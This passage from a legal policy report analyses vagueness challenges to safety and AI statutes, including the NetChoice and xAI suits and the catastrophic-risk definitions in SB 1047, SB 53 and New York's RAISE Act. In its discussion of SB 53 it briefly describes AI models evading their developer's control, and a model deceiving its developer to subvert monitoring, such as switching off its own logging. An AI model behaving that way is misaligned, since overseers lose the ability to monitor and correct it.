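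The Gree companies paid $91 million in penalties, including a civil penalty of about $15.5 million, according to Grooms et al. Chu and Loh were the first executives to go on trial for breaking the reporting duty. In November 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted them of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the United States, but acquitted them of wire fraud. Prosecutors asked for ten years in prison for each man, and the defence asked for probation. In June 2025 the judge sentenced Chu to 38 months and Loh to 40.

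Both men appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. As of October 2026, that court does not appear to have decided the case, and no judge appears to have ruled on whether the reporting duty was too vague to support their convictions. The case is evidence that the government can enforce this wording with prison terms, but it sets no precedent that the wording is clear enough.

A vagueness argument would probably have failed on these facts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*, the trial evidence included multiple reports that the machines were defective and could catch fire, and Chu and Loh knew they had to report this information.

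Companies have contested the duty in civil cases too. In *United States v. Spectrum Brands* (Justia), a federal judge in Wisconsin rejected the company's procedural defences and found that it had reported a problem with its carafe handles years too late. Mondaq's *Criminal Sentencing In Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026) describes a more recent prosecution over air conditioners linked to more than 40 fires and one death. Royal Sovereign had told the CPSC that it knew of two fires when it knew of at least 16. It paid the maximum civil penalty of $16,025,000, then pleaded guilty, and in April 2026 a court fined it another $8 million. A company that pleads guilty gives the court little reason to consider whether the statute is vague.

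A company that is unsure whether a risk is unreasonable can comply with a reporting duty by filing a report and letting the agency decide. The report may lead to a recall, but reporting too much does not break the reporting law. An employer with a duty to prevent harm has no equally simple way to comply when it is unsure which precautions to take.

### Drugs that resemble other drugs

The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 deals with chemists who alter an illegal drug slightly so that it no longer matches the government's list. The Act covers a substance whose chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in the two most restricted categories, schedules I and II. Its definition also mentions a similar or greater effect on the central nervous system, and a seller's claim or intention that the substance has such an effect. The government accepted that it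 had to prove both a similar structure and an actual, claimed or intended effect. If the seller means people to consume the substance, the law treats it as a schedule I drug, with the same prison terms.

Stephen McFadden supplied a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, with "bath salts", white powders that he compared to cocaine and crystal meth. Some packets were labeled "not for human consumption", and others were labeled as free of certain drugs and their analogues. The trial judge told the jury that McFadden had to know he was distributing a substance with effects similar to those of a controlled drug, but not that he had to know the law controlled it. The jury convicted him on nine counts.

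In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), Justice Thomas wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that this instruction was incomplete. The government had to prove that McFadden knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. It could do so by showing either that he knew federal drug law covered the powder, even if he couldn't identify it, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue. The Court set aside the appeals court's judgment and told it to decide whether the error had affected the verdict.

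McFadden argued that the law would be unconstitutionally vague unless prosecutors always had to prove that he knew the powder's structure and effects. Thomas replied that the law was unambiguous, so the Court could not choose a different reading to save it. He added that a knowledge requirement helps reduce vagueness concerns because it narrows a ban and limits prosecutors' discretion.

*McFadden* supports the "substantially similar" test less than it first appears to. The Court did not decide whether the test was indeterminate, and Thomas wrote that if it was, McFadden's proposed knowledge requirement "would do nothing to cure that infirmity". If two chemists cannot agree on whether one molecule is similar enough to another, asking a jury whether the seller knew it was similar enough won't settle their disagreement. Requiring proof that the seller knew the substance was legally controlled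 is more useful, because it protects people who had no idea that they were breaking a drug law.

Chief Justice Roberts thought the Court had weakened that protection by saying that a person who knows he is selling heroin is guilty even if he doesn't know that heroin is on the schedules. Roberts objected that people may not know the legal status of less famous drugs. He gave the example of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, of which only hydrocodone was a controlled substance. He considered the majority's remarks unnecessary to the decision and said that later courts should not treat them as binding.

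### What the surviving laws have in common

All four laws apply to something real that a judge or jury can examine, whether a well, a hotel's computers, a dehumidifier or a bag of powder. Scalia relied on this feature in *Johnson* when he reassured legislatures about risk standards for real-world conduct. The laws differ in where people can find out what the loose words mean.

| Law | What the court examines | What gives the words content | Position on vagueness |
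|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Career Criminal Act, residual clause | an imagined typical crime | four listed crimes with little in common | void |
| General duty clause | one employer's workplace | industry practice and the employer's own knowledge | the D.C. Circuit has repeatedly rejected challenges |
| FTC Act, "unfair" practices | one company's conduct | the statute's test of harm and benefit, FTC guidance and earlier cases | the Third Circuit found fair notice in *Wyndham* |
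| Consumer Product Safety Act, reporting duty | one product and the reports about it | CPSC regulations and the company's own information | no ruling found in the Gree case |
| Analogue Act | one substance | the drug schedules and the seller's knowledge | knowledge helps; the Supreme Court did not decide whether the similarity test is too vague |

Industry knowledge mattered most in *TCP Specialists*, where an expert could testify to a common practice and a specific distance. It would give little guidance to a drug dealer, who has no similar industry source on the chemistry of bath salts. The FTC's earlier cases helped in *Wyndham* because they dealt with similar security failures, and they would have helped less if the hackers had used a new method. No source of guidance appears in all four laws, so a court is unlikely to treat any one of them as essential.

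The facts of these cases also made them easy for the government. TCP's supervisor knew that the pipe could burst, Wyndham had suffered three breaches, and Gree USA's owners had reports of fires. Unlike these defendants, a frontier developer might face a danger that is new to everyone, because its models may have abilities that no earlier model had. It might also have no industry practice or past case to follow.

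The general duty clause covers only recognized hazards, which leaves out new dangers. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) once upheld a judge's decision to cancel a citation because the government had not proved that either the industry or the employer recognized the hazard. The employer won without having to argue that the law was vague, though one commissioner dissented on the ground that the judge had misapplied the precedents.

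## How have vagueness challenges to technology and AI laws gone so far?

Technology companies and their trade groups have challenged several state laws before anyone enforced them, so judges had no actual incident to examine and worked mainly from the wording. In March 2026, two federal courts ruled on California laws about a week apart. An appeals court kept parts of a children's online code on hold because they were probably too vague, while a trial judge refused to suspend an AI transparency law whose challenger had also called it vague. A suit against Colorado's AI discrimination law stalled, and the state then replaced the law.

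### California's children's code

In 2022 the California legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which regulates online services that children under 18 are likely to use. Only the state attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties, which for each affected child are up to $2,500 per negligent violation and $7,500 per intentional violation. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost a company $25 million.

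NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the Act took effect. A federal trial judge blocked the whole Act in 2023 and, after an appeal returned most of the case to her, blocked it again. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit lifted most of the second order but left five restrictions on hold because NetChoice was likely to prove them unconstitutionally vague.

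| Restriction | What it bars | Disputed words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful use | using a child's personal information in a way the business knows, or has reason to know, is harmful | "materially detrimental to the physical health, mental health, or well-being of a child" |
| Profiling | profiling a child by default, unless the business has safeguards and either needs the profile for the service or has a compelling reason | "best interests of children" |
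| Collection | collecting, selling, sharing or keeping information the service does not need, without a compelling reason | "best interests of children" |
| Reuse | using a child's information for a new purpose, without a compelling reason | "best interests of children" |
| Dark patterns | using manipulative interfaces to get children to give up data or privacy, or to do something the business knows, or has reason to know, is harmful | "materially detrimental to the child's physical health, mental health, or well-being" |

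NetChoice objected that the Act did not define "material detriment", "well-being" or "best interests". California answered that the first two had ordinary meanings. It said a use of data was materially detrimental if it caused meaningful harm to a child's physical state, mental state, or overall health and happiness. Its examples were companies using a child's data to connect the child with a would-be abuser, or to recommend tobacco, alcohol or gambling.

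The panel called these "extreme examples at the margins" and thought that sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings raised harder questions. California's paraphrase doesn't resolve them, since "meaningful" is as open-ended as "material". Suppose a video app uses a 14-year-old's viewing history to choose the next clip, and she goes to bed an hour late. The company could easily have predicted this, but the Act doesn't specify whether losing one hour of sleep is material or whether she would have to lose an hour a night for a month.

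The state's examples were clear violations, so under the all-applications rule from *Hoffman Estates* they might have saved the ban from a facial challenge. The panel instead relied on a 1999 Supreme Court opinion that allows a facial attack when vagueness "permeates the text" of a law. The panel did not cite *Johnson* but reached the same result.

### One child among millions

The Act refers to detriment to "a child" or "the child", and the panel gave weight to the singular. A business that designs a product for millions of children could be liable whenever one of them suffers a harm that a regulator considers material. The panel thought this made subjective enforcement especially likely. Compliance is also hard to plan because children differ so much. A notification that one child ignores may keep another awake. The Cincinnati ban on annoying passers-by had a similar flaw.

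California could have avoided some of this by arguing that the Act concerned the effect on an ordinary child, though no such argument appears in the opinion. The state's courts could still read the Act that way. That would remove the problem of the unusually sensitive child, but a company would still have to decide how much lost sleep was too much for an ordinary child.

The state pointed to family law for the meaning of "best interests of children," since California judges use almost the same phrase to decide custody, guardianship and delinquency cases. *Connally* accepted that kind of settled meaning, but the panel found that this one depended on how family courts work. A custody judge has one child, a factual record and evidence about two homes, and California's highest court has said that bright-line rules are inappropriate there. A website operator has to decide in advance whether a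 practice is good for every child who might use the site, while knowing very little about any of them.

That reasoning is persuasive about the phrase "best interests", but it may go too far for the restrictions that contain it. The profiling, collection and reuse rules use the phrase only in exceptions. A business that collects only the data its service needs, and never reuses that data for another purpose, can obey the collection and reuse rules without knowing what the phrase means. The panel did not discuss this point. However, a business needs to know how far an exception extends before relying on it, and the exceptions may have been important to the legislature's compromise. The ban on harmful use gives businesses no similarly sure way to comply, so the case against it is stronger.

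### Why "reason to know" did not help

California also argued that the bans on harmful use and dark patterns applied only to a business that knew, or had reason to know, of the harm. In the state's view, a company did not have to investigate whether an interface would harm a child, but only to act on what it already knew.

The panel accepted from *Hoffman Estates* that scienter can reduce vagueness, but found that it did not help when what a defendant had to know was itself vague. It contrasted the Act with a federal law against possessing pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine, with "reasonable cause to believe" that someone will use it to make illegal drugs. A seller may not know what a customer plans to do with 500 boxes, but the customer's plan is a fact, and a jury can decide whether the seller knew enough to have reasonable cause to believe it involved making drugs.

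The panel wrote that without statutory guidance on what material detriment means, the scienter requirement "does not solve its vagueness". A company could know everything about a girl who stayed up late, including which clip kept her awake and how long she slept, and still not know whether her tiredness counted as a material detriment under the law. Better research would not settle that question.

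Thomas had said much the same about chemical similarity in *McFadden*. *NetChoice* applies the point to a business regulation with civil penalties and a weaker mental-state requirement. "Reason to know" covers a company that should have inferred the harm but did not. A law that required actual knowledge would protect more people from surprise, but on the panel's reasoning it would also fail if nobody could tell which harms counted.

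### How much did free speech matter?

The panel began its discussion of vagueness with Kennedy's call in *Fox* for "rigorous adherence" to the doctrine when speech is involved, but it did not mention speech again in explaining what was wrong with the five restrictions. It cited the range of possible harms, the focus on a single child and the poor fit with family law. None of these reasons depends on a company withholding something it wants to publish. The trial judge had also found that NetChoice was unlikely to win its facial free-speech claims against the same restrictions.

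The free-speech setting may have made the panel less forgiving, but the opinion doesn't show by how much. An attorney general defending a safety law that doesn't affect speech will say that the *NetChoice* panel applied the strict version of the test. A company challenging that law can reply that the panel never found that the five restrictions limited anyone's speech.

The panel did not discuss the factors in *Hoffman Estates* that favoured California either. The Act regulates businesses, carries only civil penalties, and restricts companies with legal departments. The panel cited *Hoffman Estates* twice, once for the idea that the tolerable degree of vagueness depends on the kind of law, but it did not say that this law deserved more tolerance. It also did not discuss whether multiplying penalties by the number of children justified less tolerance.

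The panel was reviewing a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that NetChoice was likely to win. California had not seriously contested the other requirements for an injunction. The case went back to the trial judge. Further evidence might change her view of the Act's effects on speech, but it seems less likely to change the answer on vagueness, because the panel objected to the text itself.

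### The challenge that failed

NetChoice lost its broader challenge, based on free speech rather than vagueness, to the Act's definition of covered businesses. It argued that the definition singled out certain speech because businesses had to examine their own content to know whether they were covered, and that this made every rule in the Act suspect. The trial judge had agreed and blocked the whole Act partly for that reason.

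A service is "likely to be accessed by children" if it is reasonable to expect, based on six indicators, that children will access it. Some indicators concern content, such as cartoons, games or advertisements marketed to children, and others concern the audience, such as reliable evidence that a "significant number" of children routinely use the service. The panel read each indicator as sufficient by itself, so a ride-hailing app with many teenage passengers could qualify on its audience figures, regardless of its content.

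A challenger who asks a court to strike down a law on its face for restricting speech has to show the full range of the law's applications and prove that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the rest. NetChoice had concentrated on companies that publish content and had not built a record on the ticket sellers, payment apps and exercise equipment that the state had raised as examples. The panel noted that NetChoice could have challenged the Act as it applied to some of its members, which would have required less proof.

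The vagueness claims succeeded without any such survey because the panel could find the defect by reading the provisions and thinking of examples. Vagueness may therefore be easier to prove for a company that wants to challenge a law before enforcement, but only if the wording is unclear in most situations, not just the company's own.

One provision that survived a vagueness claim is closer to the risk-based duties in AI laws. The Act requires a business to estimate the ages of child users "with a reasonable level of certainty appropriate to the risks" from its data practices, or else give all users the protections meant for children. The trial judge found that NetChoice was unlikely to show that this was vague. The panel did not review that finding and sent the provision back on free-speech questions. A trial judge's preliminary view has little weight as precedent, but the same judge who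 rejected "material detriment" did not have a similar objection to a duty to take care in proportion to risk.

### xAI and the summary of training data

AB 2013, a California law in force since January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop them. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points, any copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer collected the data. The list is not exhaustive, so it is a catch-all as this report uses the term.

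xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since become SpaceXAI, makes the chatbot Grok. It sued on 29 December 2025. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the company published a limited disclosure of its own the next day, then asked the court for a preliminary injunction in January. It claimed that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak and was unconstitutionally vague.

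Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI an injunction in early March. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces his reasoning on vagueness at length. xAI mainly objected that the law's list of topics was open-ended, leaving the company with "no way of knowing what additional information must be provided". Bernal answered that the Ninth Circuit had accepted criteria with no list of factors, so an incomplete list was probably clear enough.

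That inference is weaker than it looks, since Scalia found in *Johnson* that a list can make a general phrase less clear. But AB 2013's topics are all facts about datasets, most of which a developer would need for its own work. Someone deciding what else belongs in the summary can look for similar information, which nobody could do with the burglary, extortion and explosives listed in the *Johnson* statute.

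xAI also objected that the law did not define "dataset" or "data point". Bernal noted that the company used "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint and had not claimed that the industry found the word ambiguous. A developer can use a word daily without knowing its legal limits, and it might reasonably wonder whether one crawl of the web counts as one dataset or as thousands. The uncertainty matters less here because the law lets developers give the number of data points in general ranges. Other companies have also managed to respond: CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide by an advocacy group that supports the law, links to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Industry practice of that sort helped the government in *TCP Specialists*, though two companies' disclosures do not prove that either one complied fully.

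Bernal found two other objections premature. The law sometimes refers to "training" data and sometimes to "development" data, and he wanted evidence of how the legislature and the industry used these terms before deciding whether the difference caused confusion. xAI also questioned whether it had to report on systems it licensed from others or built into its own. He replied that xAI had brought an as-applied challenge without alleging that it had any such systems. A facial challenge might have let xAI raise problems the law posed for other developers, but it would have been harder to win.

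According to the law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*, the judge held only that xAI had not met the standard for emergency relief and did not rule that the law was constitutional. He acknowledged that evidence might later change the answer on vagueness.

Bernal ruled before the Ninth Circuit decided *NetChoice*, but the decisions are compatible. AB 2013 requires a developer to describe data it has already used, while the children's code required a business to predict how its practices would affect people it had never met and judge whether the effect was bad enough. A developer unsure whether AB 2013 covers an item can usually add a sentence about it to its summary, although xAI would object that some of these additions would reveal trade secrets.

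### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in March and filed its opening brief in May. California's answer, as Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, reported, was that the law advanced "an important governmental interest" in transparency. That responds to the free-speech claim, on which most of the public argument has concentrated. On vagueness, the most detailed answer to xAI remains Bernal's.

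The judges heard argument on 18 November 2026. They appeared sceptical of xAI and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). Questions about other disclosure laws reveal little about the judges' view of the vagueness claim. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

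The free-speech ruling could affect laws well beyond those on training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported that some legal experts worry a broad ruling could endanger the transparency rules in frontier AI laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It judged that a win for xAI on vagueness would probably threaten other laws less. That seems right, because a finding that "high-level summary" is too vague would not decide whether different words in another statute are, while a new free-speech test for compelled disclosure would apply to all of these laws.

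### Colorado replaces its law

xAI challenged a broader law, Colorado's SB 24-205, which the governor signed in May 2024. It required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination", and it placed further duties on businesses that used those systems. Only the attorney general could enforce it, and penalties ran up to $20,000 per violation, according to Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. The legislature had already postponed the law's effective date from February to June 2026 when xAI sued on 9 April 2026.

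Vagueness was one of four constitutional claims in xAI's suit against Colorado's AI Act, alongside free speech, interstate commerce and equal protection. Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* quotes xAI's allegation that the law "fails to adequately define essential terms such as" high-risk system, algorithmic discrimination and historical discrimination. xAI also alleged that this vagueness "invites arbitrary enforcement" because the attorney general alone could enforce the law. Cahill's summary adds that the law left key terms to the attorney general's later rules. A developer would then have to wait for the enforcing office to finish those rules before it could know its duties.

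The word "adequately" matters because the law did define two of those terms. As the National Law Review explains, algorithmic discrimination meant any condition in which the use of an AI system resulted in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavoured people because of age, race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. A system was high-risk if it was a "substantial factor" in decisions about matters such as education, jobs or health care. These definitions are contestable but far more specific than "well-being". The word "unlawful" ties the first to existing discrimination law, and the second applies to what a system does in a particular decision.

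xAI also attacked "reasonable care", which is probably its weakest target. Courts have applied that standard in negligence cases for generations, so it has a settled common-law meaning. The company could say that nobody yet knows what reasonable care against biased outputs requires from the developer of a general-purpose chatbot. That is a better argument about AI than about the phrase. "Historical discrimination" was more exposed. It appeared in an exemption for systems that expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", and a developer relying on the exemption would have to decide which history counted.

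The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, but its complaint raised only equal protection and did not challenge the law as vague, the National Law Review reports. The department argued that the law pushed developers to adjust their systems by race and sex to avoid statistical disparities, and that the diversity exemption authorized discrimination outright.

Colorado did not have to defend the law's wording in court that spring, because both sides asked for a pause and a magistrate judge granted it in late April. According to Gibson's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), the agreement suspended both enforcement and the case deadlines. Attorney General Phil Weiser agreed not to act against xAI in the meantime, according to Colorado Politics' *Fate of new AI regulation bill in Colorado* (2026). Nothing on the public record suggests that he has since answered the vagueness claim.

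On 14 May the governor signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced SB 24-205. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that the new law drops the category of "high-risk" systems. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, and it focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, says the new law removes many of the provisions xAI attacked and may make some or all of the company's claims moot, so a court would no longer need to decide them.

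The suit may not be over, because the agreement lets xAI return to court within 28 days of a triggering event. The available accounts differ on what that event is. According to HR Dive (2026), it is Colorado's adoption of either implementing rules or replacement legislation. According to Colorado Politics, it is the completion of rulemaking, including rulemaking for a replacement law. The second version fits later events better, since the attorney general scheduled a hearing on proposed rules for 26 October 2026 and enforcement was still on hold that month, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. If xAI renews its vagueness claim, it will need a new argument. "Materially influence" is loose, but final rules could define it before any court has to.

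No judge has ruled on whether "high-risk" or "algorithmic discrimination" was too vague. Colorado's rewrite of the law isn't evidence that the terms were, because the state also faced federal objections and an open-ended delay.

### No challenge yet to a frontier safety law

As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have brought a vagueness challenge to a frontier AI safety statute. The suits discussed here concern children's data, training-data summaries and discrimination. They are relevant to SB 53 and similar laws only because a ruling on compelled disclosure might affect those laws' reporting duties.

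xAI is the AI developer most active in these cases, and in a third suit it appears not to have claimed vagueness at all. Minnesota's HF 1606 bans AI "nudification" tools, which generate realistic images of intimate body parts that were not in the original picture. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, 25 times the maximum under Colorado's old law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a litigation tracker, lists only free-speech theories. The likeliest explanation is that the ban describes a specific act, so a developer has little trouble telling what it forbids.

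The Minnesota case also shows that delay can defeat a company's attempt to block a new law early. xAI sued nearly three months after the governor signed the ban and asked for emergency relief three days before it took effect. The judge refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because of the delay and because xAI had not shown irreparable harm, and the company appealed. In the AB 2013 case, xAI met the standing requirement before California had enforced the law, but Bernal found too little evidence in the record to support an as-applied vagueness claim. A frontier developer would need to sue promptly and bring evidence of a real decision that the statute's wording left it unable to make.

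## What do the catastrophic-harm clauses in AI laws say?

Three states have passed frontier AI safety laws, and all three define catastrophe the same way. An incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, and must come from one of a few listed causes. In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill with a broader definition that ended in a catch-all, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

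The vetoed bill was SB 1047. The enacted laws are California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315. All four concern the largest models, chiefly those that took more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) to train.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Term defined | "critical harm" | "catastrophic risk" |
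| Level of risk | "unreasonable risk" of a critical harm | "foreseeable and material risk" |
| Link to the model | the model causes or "materially enables" the harm | the developer's activities "materially contribute" to the harm |
| Casualties | "mass casualties", with no number | more than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| Damage | at least $500 million, for the cyberattack and crime items | more than $1 billion |
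| Weapons | creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one |
| Cyberattacks | attacks on critical infrastructure, by the model or with its "precise instructions" | attacks by a model with no meaningful human oversight |
| Crimes | conduct with limited human oversight that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | conduct with no meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft |
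| Loss of control | no separate item | "evading the control" of the developer or user |
| Catch-all | other grave harms of comparable severity | none |
| Main exemptions | information reasonably available to the public elsewhere; harm from other software to which the model did not materially contribute | the same two in similar words; lawful federal activity; falls in the value of shares |

### The last item in SB 1047

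The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed both houses at the end of August 2024. Its definition of critical harm listed harms involving weapons, cyberattacks and crimes, then added "other grave harms to public safety and security" that were "of comparable severity" to those listed.

An earlier version of this item covered "other comparably severe threats to public safety and security", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. Legislators narrowed it in the final text by replacing "threats" with "grave harms", which excluded dangers that never hurt anyone, and by tying the comparison to particular paragraphs of the definition.

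Those paragraphs set a fairly consistent scale, since each involved mass casualties, and two could instead be met by at least $500 million of damage. But the bill did not define "mass casualties", so a developer could not tell whether a dozen deaths would be enough.

The catch-all would have covered some harms that the listed items missed. Suppose a model gave detailed help with conventional explosives to someone who then killed 200 people in a bombing. The weapons item did not include ordinary bombs, nobody attacked a computer system, and a person rather than the model committed the crime. The catch-all would very probably have applied, unless the bomber could have found the same information elsewhere.

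Readers of Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, a long blog post on an earlier version of the bill, argued informally about how broadly such words could be interpreted. One worried that judges would interpret them "in whatever way seems politically convenient". Another was willing to bet that the courts would follow the text. Both positions are understandable, because "comparable" gives a judge a scale but no rule for how close to it a harm must be.

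### Reasonable care and unreasonable risk

SB 1047 based heavy duties on this definition. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to include tests for whether the model posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The bill also required developers to take reasonable care to adopt "other appropriate measures" against such risks, which made the list of duties open-ended too.

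Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The bill prohibited the release if an unreasonable risk remained.

The bill did not define "unreasonable". In negligence cases, courts usually weigh the likelihood and size of a harm against the cost of preventing it, and a judge would probably have done the same here. If testers found that a model could sometimes help a novice past a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus, and a cheap filter blocked most of these requests, a careful developer would add the filter. It is much harder to say how often the filter could fail before the remaining risk became unreasonable, when the harm might be thousands of deaths and nobody can estimate its probability.

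Under the bill, judges deciding whether a developer had taken "reasonable care" would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. The bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive". They resemble the evidence of industry practice that the government used in *TCP Specialists*, but very few companies train such models, and all of them might be careless in the same way.

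The ban on release was stricter because it did not mention care. Under its literal wording, a developer could have taken every sensible precaution and still broken the law if a court thought the remaining risk unreasonable. A court might well have avoided that result by treating a risk as reasonable once the developer had done all it could.

The attorney general could have sought up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. The attorney general could also have sought damages, punitive damages and court orders.

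Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* describes a late amendment, requested by the AI company Anthropic, that let the attorney general sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. The final text restricted the attorney general less than this suggests. It reserved the percentage penalties for violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, and none of these had to reach the scale of a critical harm. It listed court orders separately and did not limit them to such violations.

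### SB 53 closes the list

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection in June 2025, and SB 53 was an attempt to put those recommendations into law. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

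AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Act, which defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above the casualty or damage threshold. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does one of the things the Act lists. All these conditions must be met, so a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon poses no catastrophic risk under the Act if the weapon could injure only 20 people.

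SB 53 clearly requires both the casualty threshold and one of the listed causes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explanation by a policy group, mistakenly joins the two with "or". On that reading, any model that evaded its user's control would qualify, however little damage it could do.

Besides the bombing, SB 53's closed list leaves out some cyberattacks that SB 1047 covered. Under SB 1047, an attack on critical infrastructure counted if people carried it out with a model's precise instructions. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang directed a model through an attack on a hospital network and 60 patients died, the cyberattack item would probably not apply. A lawyer could still argue that a model that ignores its safeguards is "evading the control" of its developer,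 even while it obeys its user. The Act does not define that phrase.

The listed causes match the dangers named in the Act's opening findings: "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". California has no administrative way to add others, so the legislature would have to amend the Act to cover a new kind of catastrophe. From January 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it does not have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk".

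### Why SB 53 penalises silence and broken promises

SB 53 mainly requires a company to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. Creating such a risk is not itself a violation. The Act penalises a company that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or breaks its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

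Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that releasing the model that helps novices grow a virus was illegal. Under SB 53, a large developer must assess the model and publish a summary of the results. If the developer promised in its framework to withhold such a model but releases it anyway, the state can seek a penalty. If it promised only to watch for suspicious users, and does so, the release does not violate the Act.

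The legislative record explains much of this choice. In one analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted a warning that early safety measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence might leave society unprepared for a sudden leap in capabilities. Disclosure is a way to gather that evidence. The legislature also found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. It wrote that it intended "to create more transparency", while admitting that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care".

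Bargaining probably mattered too. The industry group TechNet opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, and limited some types of incident to those that caused actual harm, according to the committee's summary of the changes.

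The Act requires the developer's framework to cover ten topics, including how the developer defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets the developer choose those thresholds. The developer therefore has a reason to promise little, since it faces penalties for breaking its framework but not for writing a lenient one. Public criticism may push it to make stricter commitments.

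The definition of catastrophic risk still affects what a company must report. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A company that catches a model switching off its own logging has to decide whether this makes an incident with more than 50 casualties materially more likely. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and a large developer that wrongly fails to report one faces the penalty.

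The Act also protects employees responsible for managing these risks when they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists.

### New York and Illinois adopt the definition

New York's RAISE Act originally defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a more demanding test than California's "foreseeable and material risk".

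An amending bill replaced the whole article before the article took effect. The bill passed the state senate 58–1 and became law on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now contains California's definition almost word for word, including the listed causes.

New York is stricter in other respects. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Frameworks must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may make rules to implement the Act, and large developers must register with the office.

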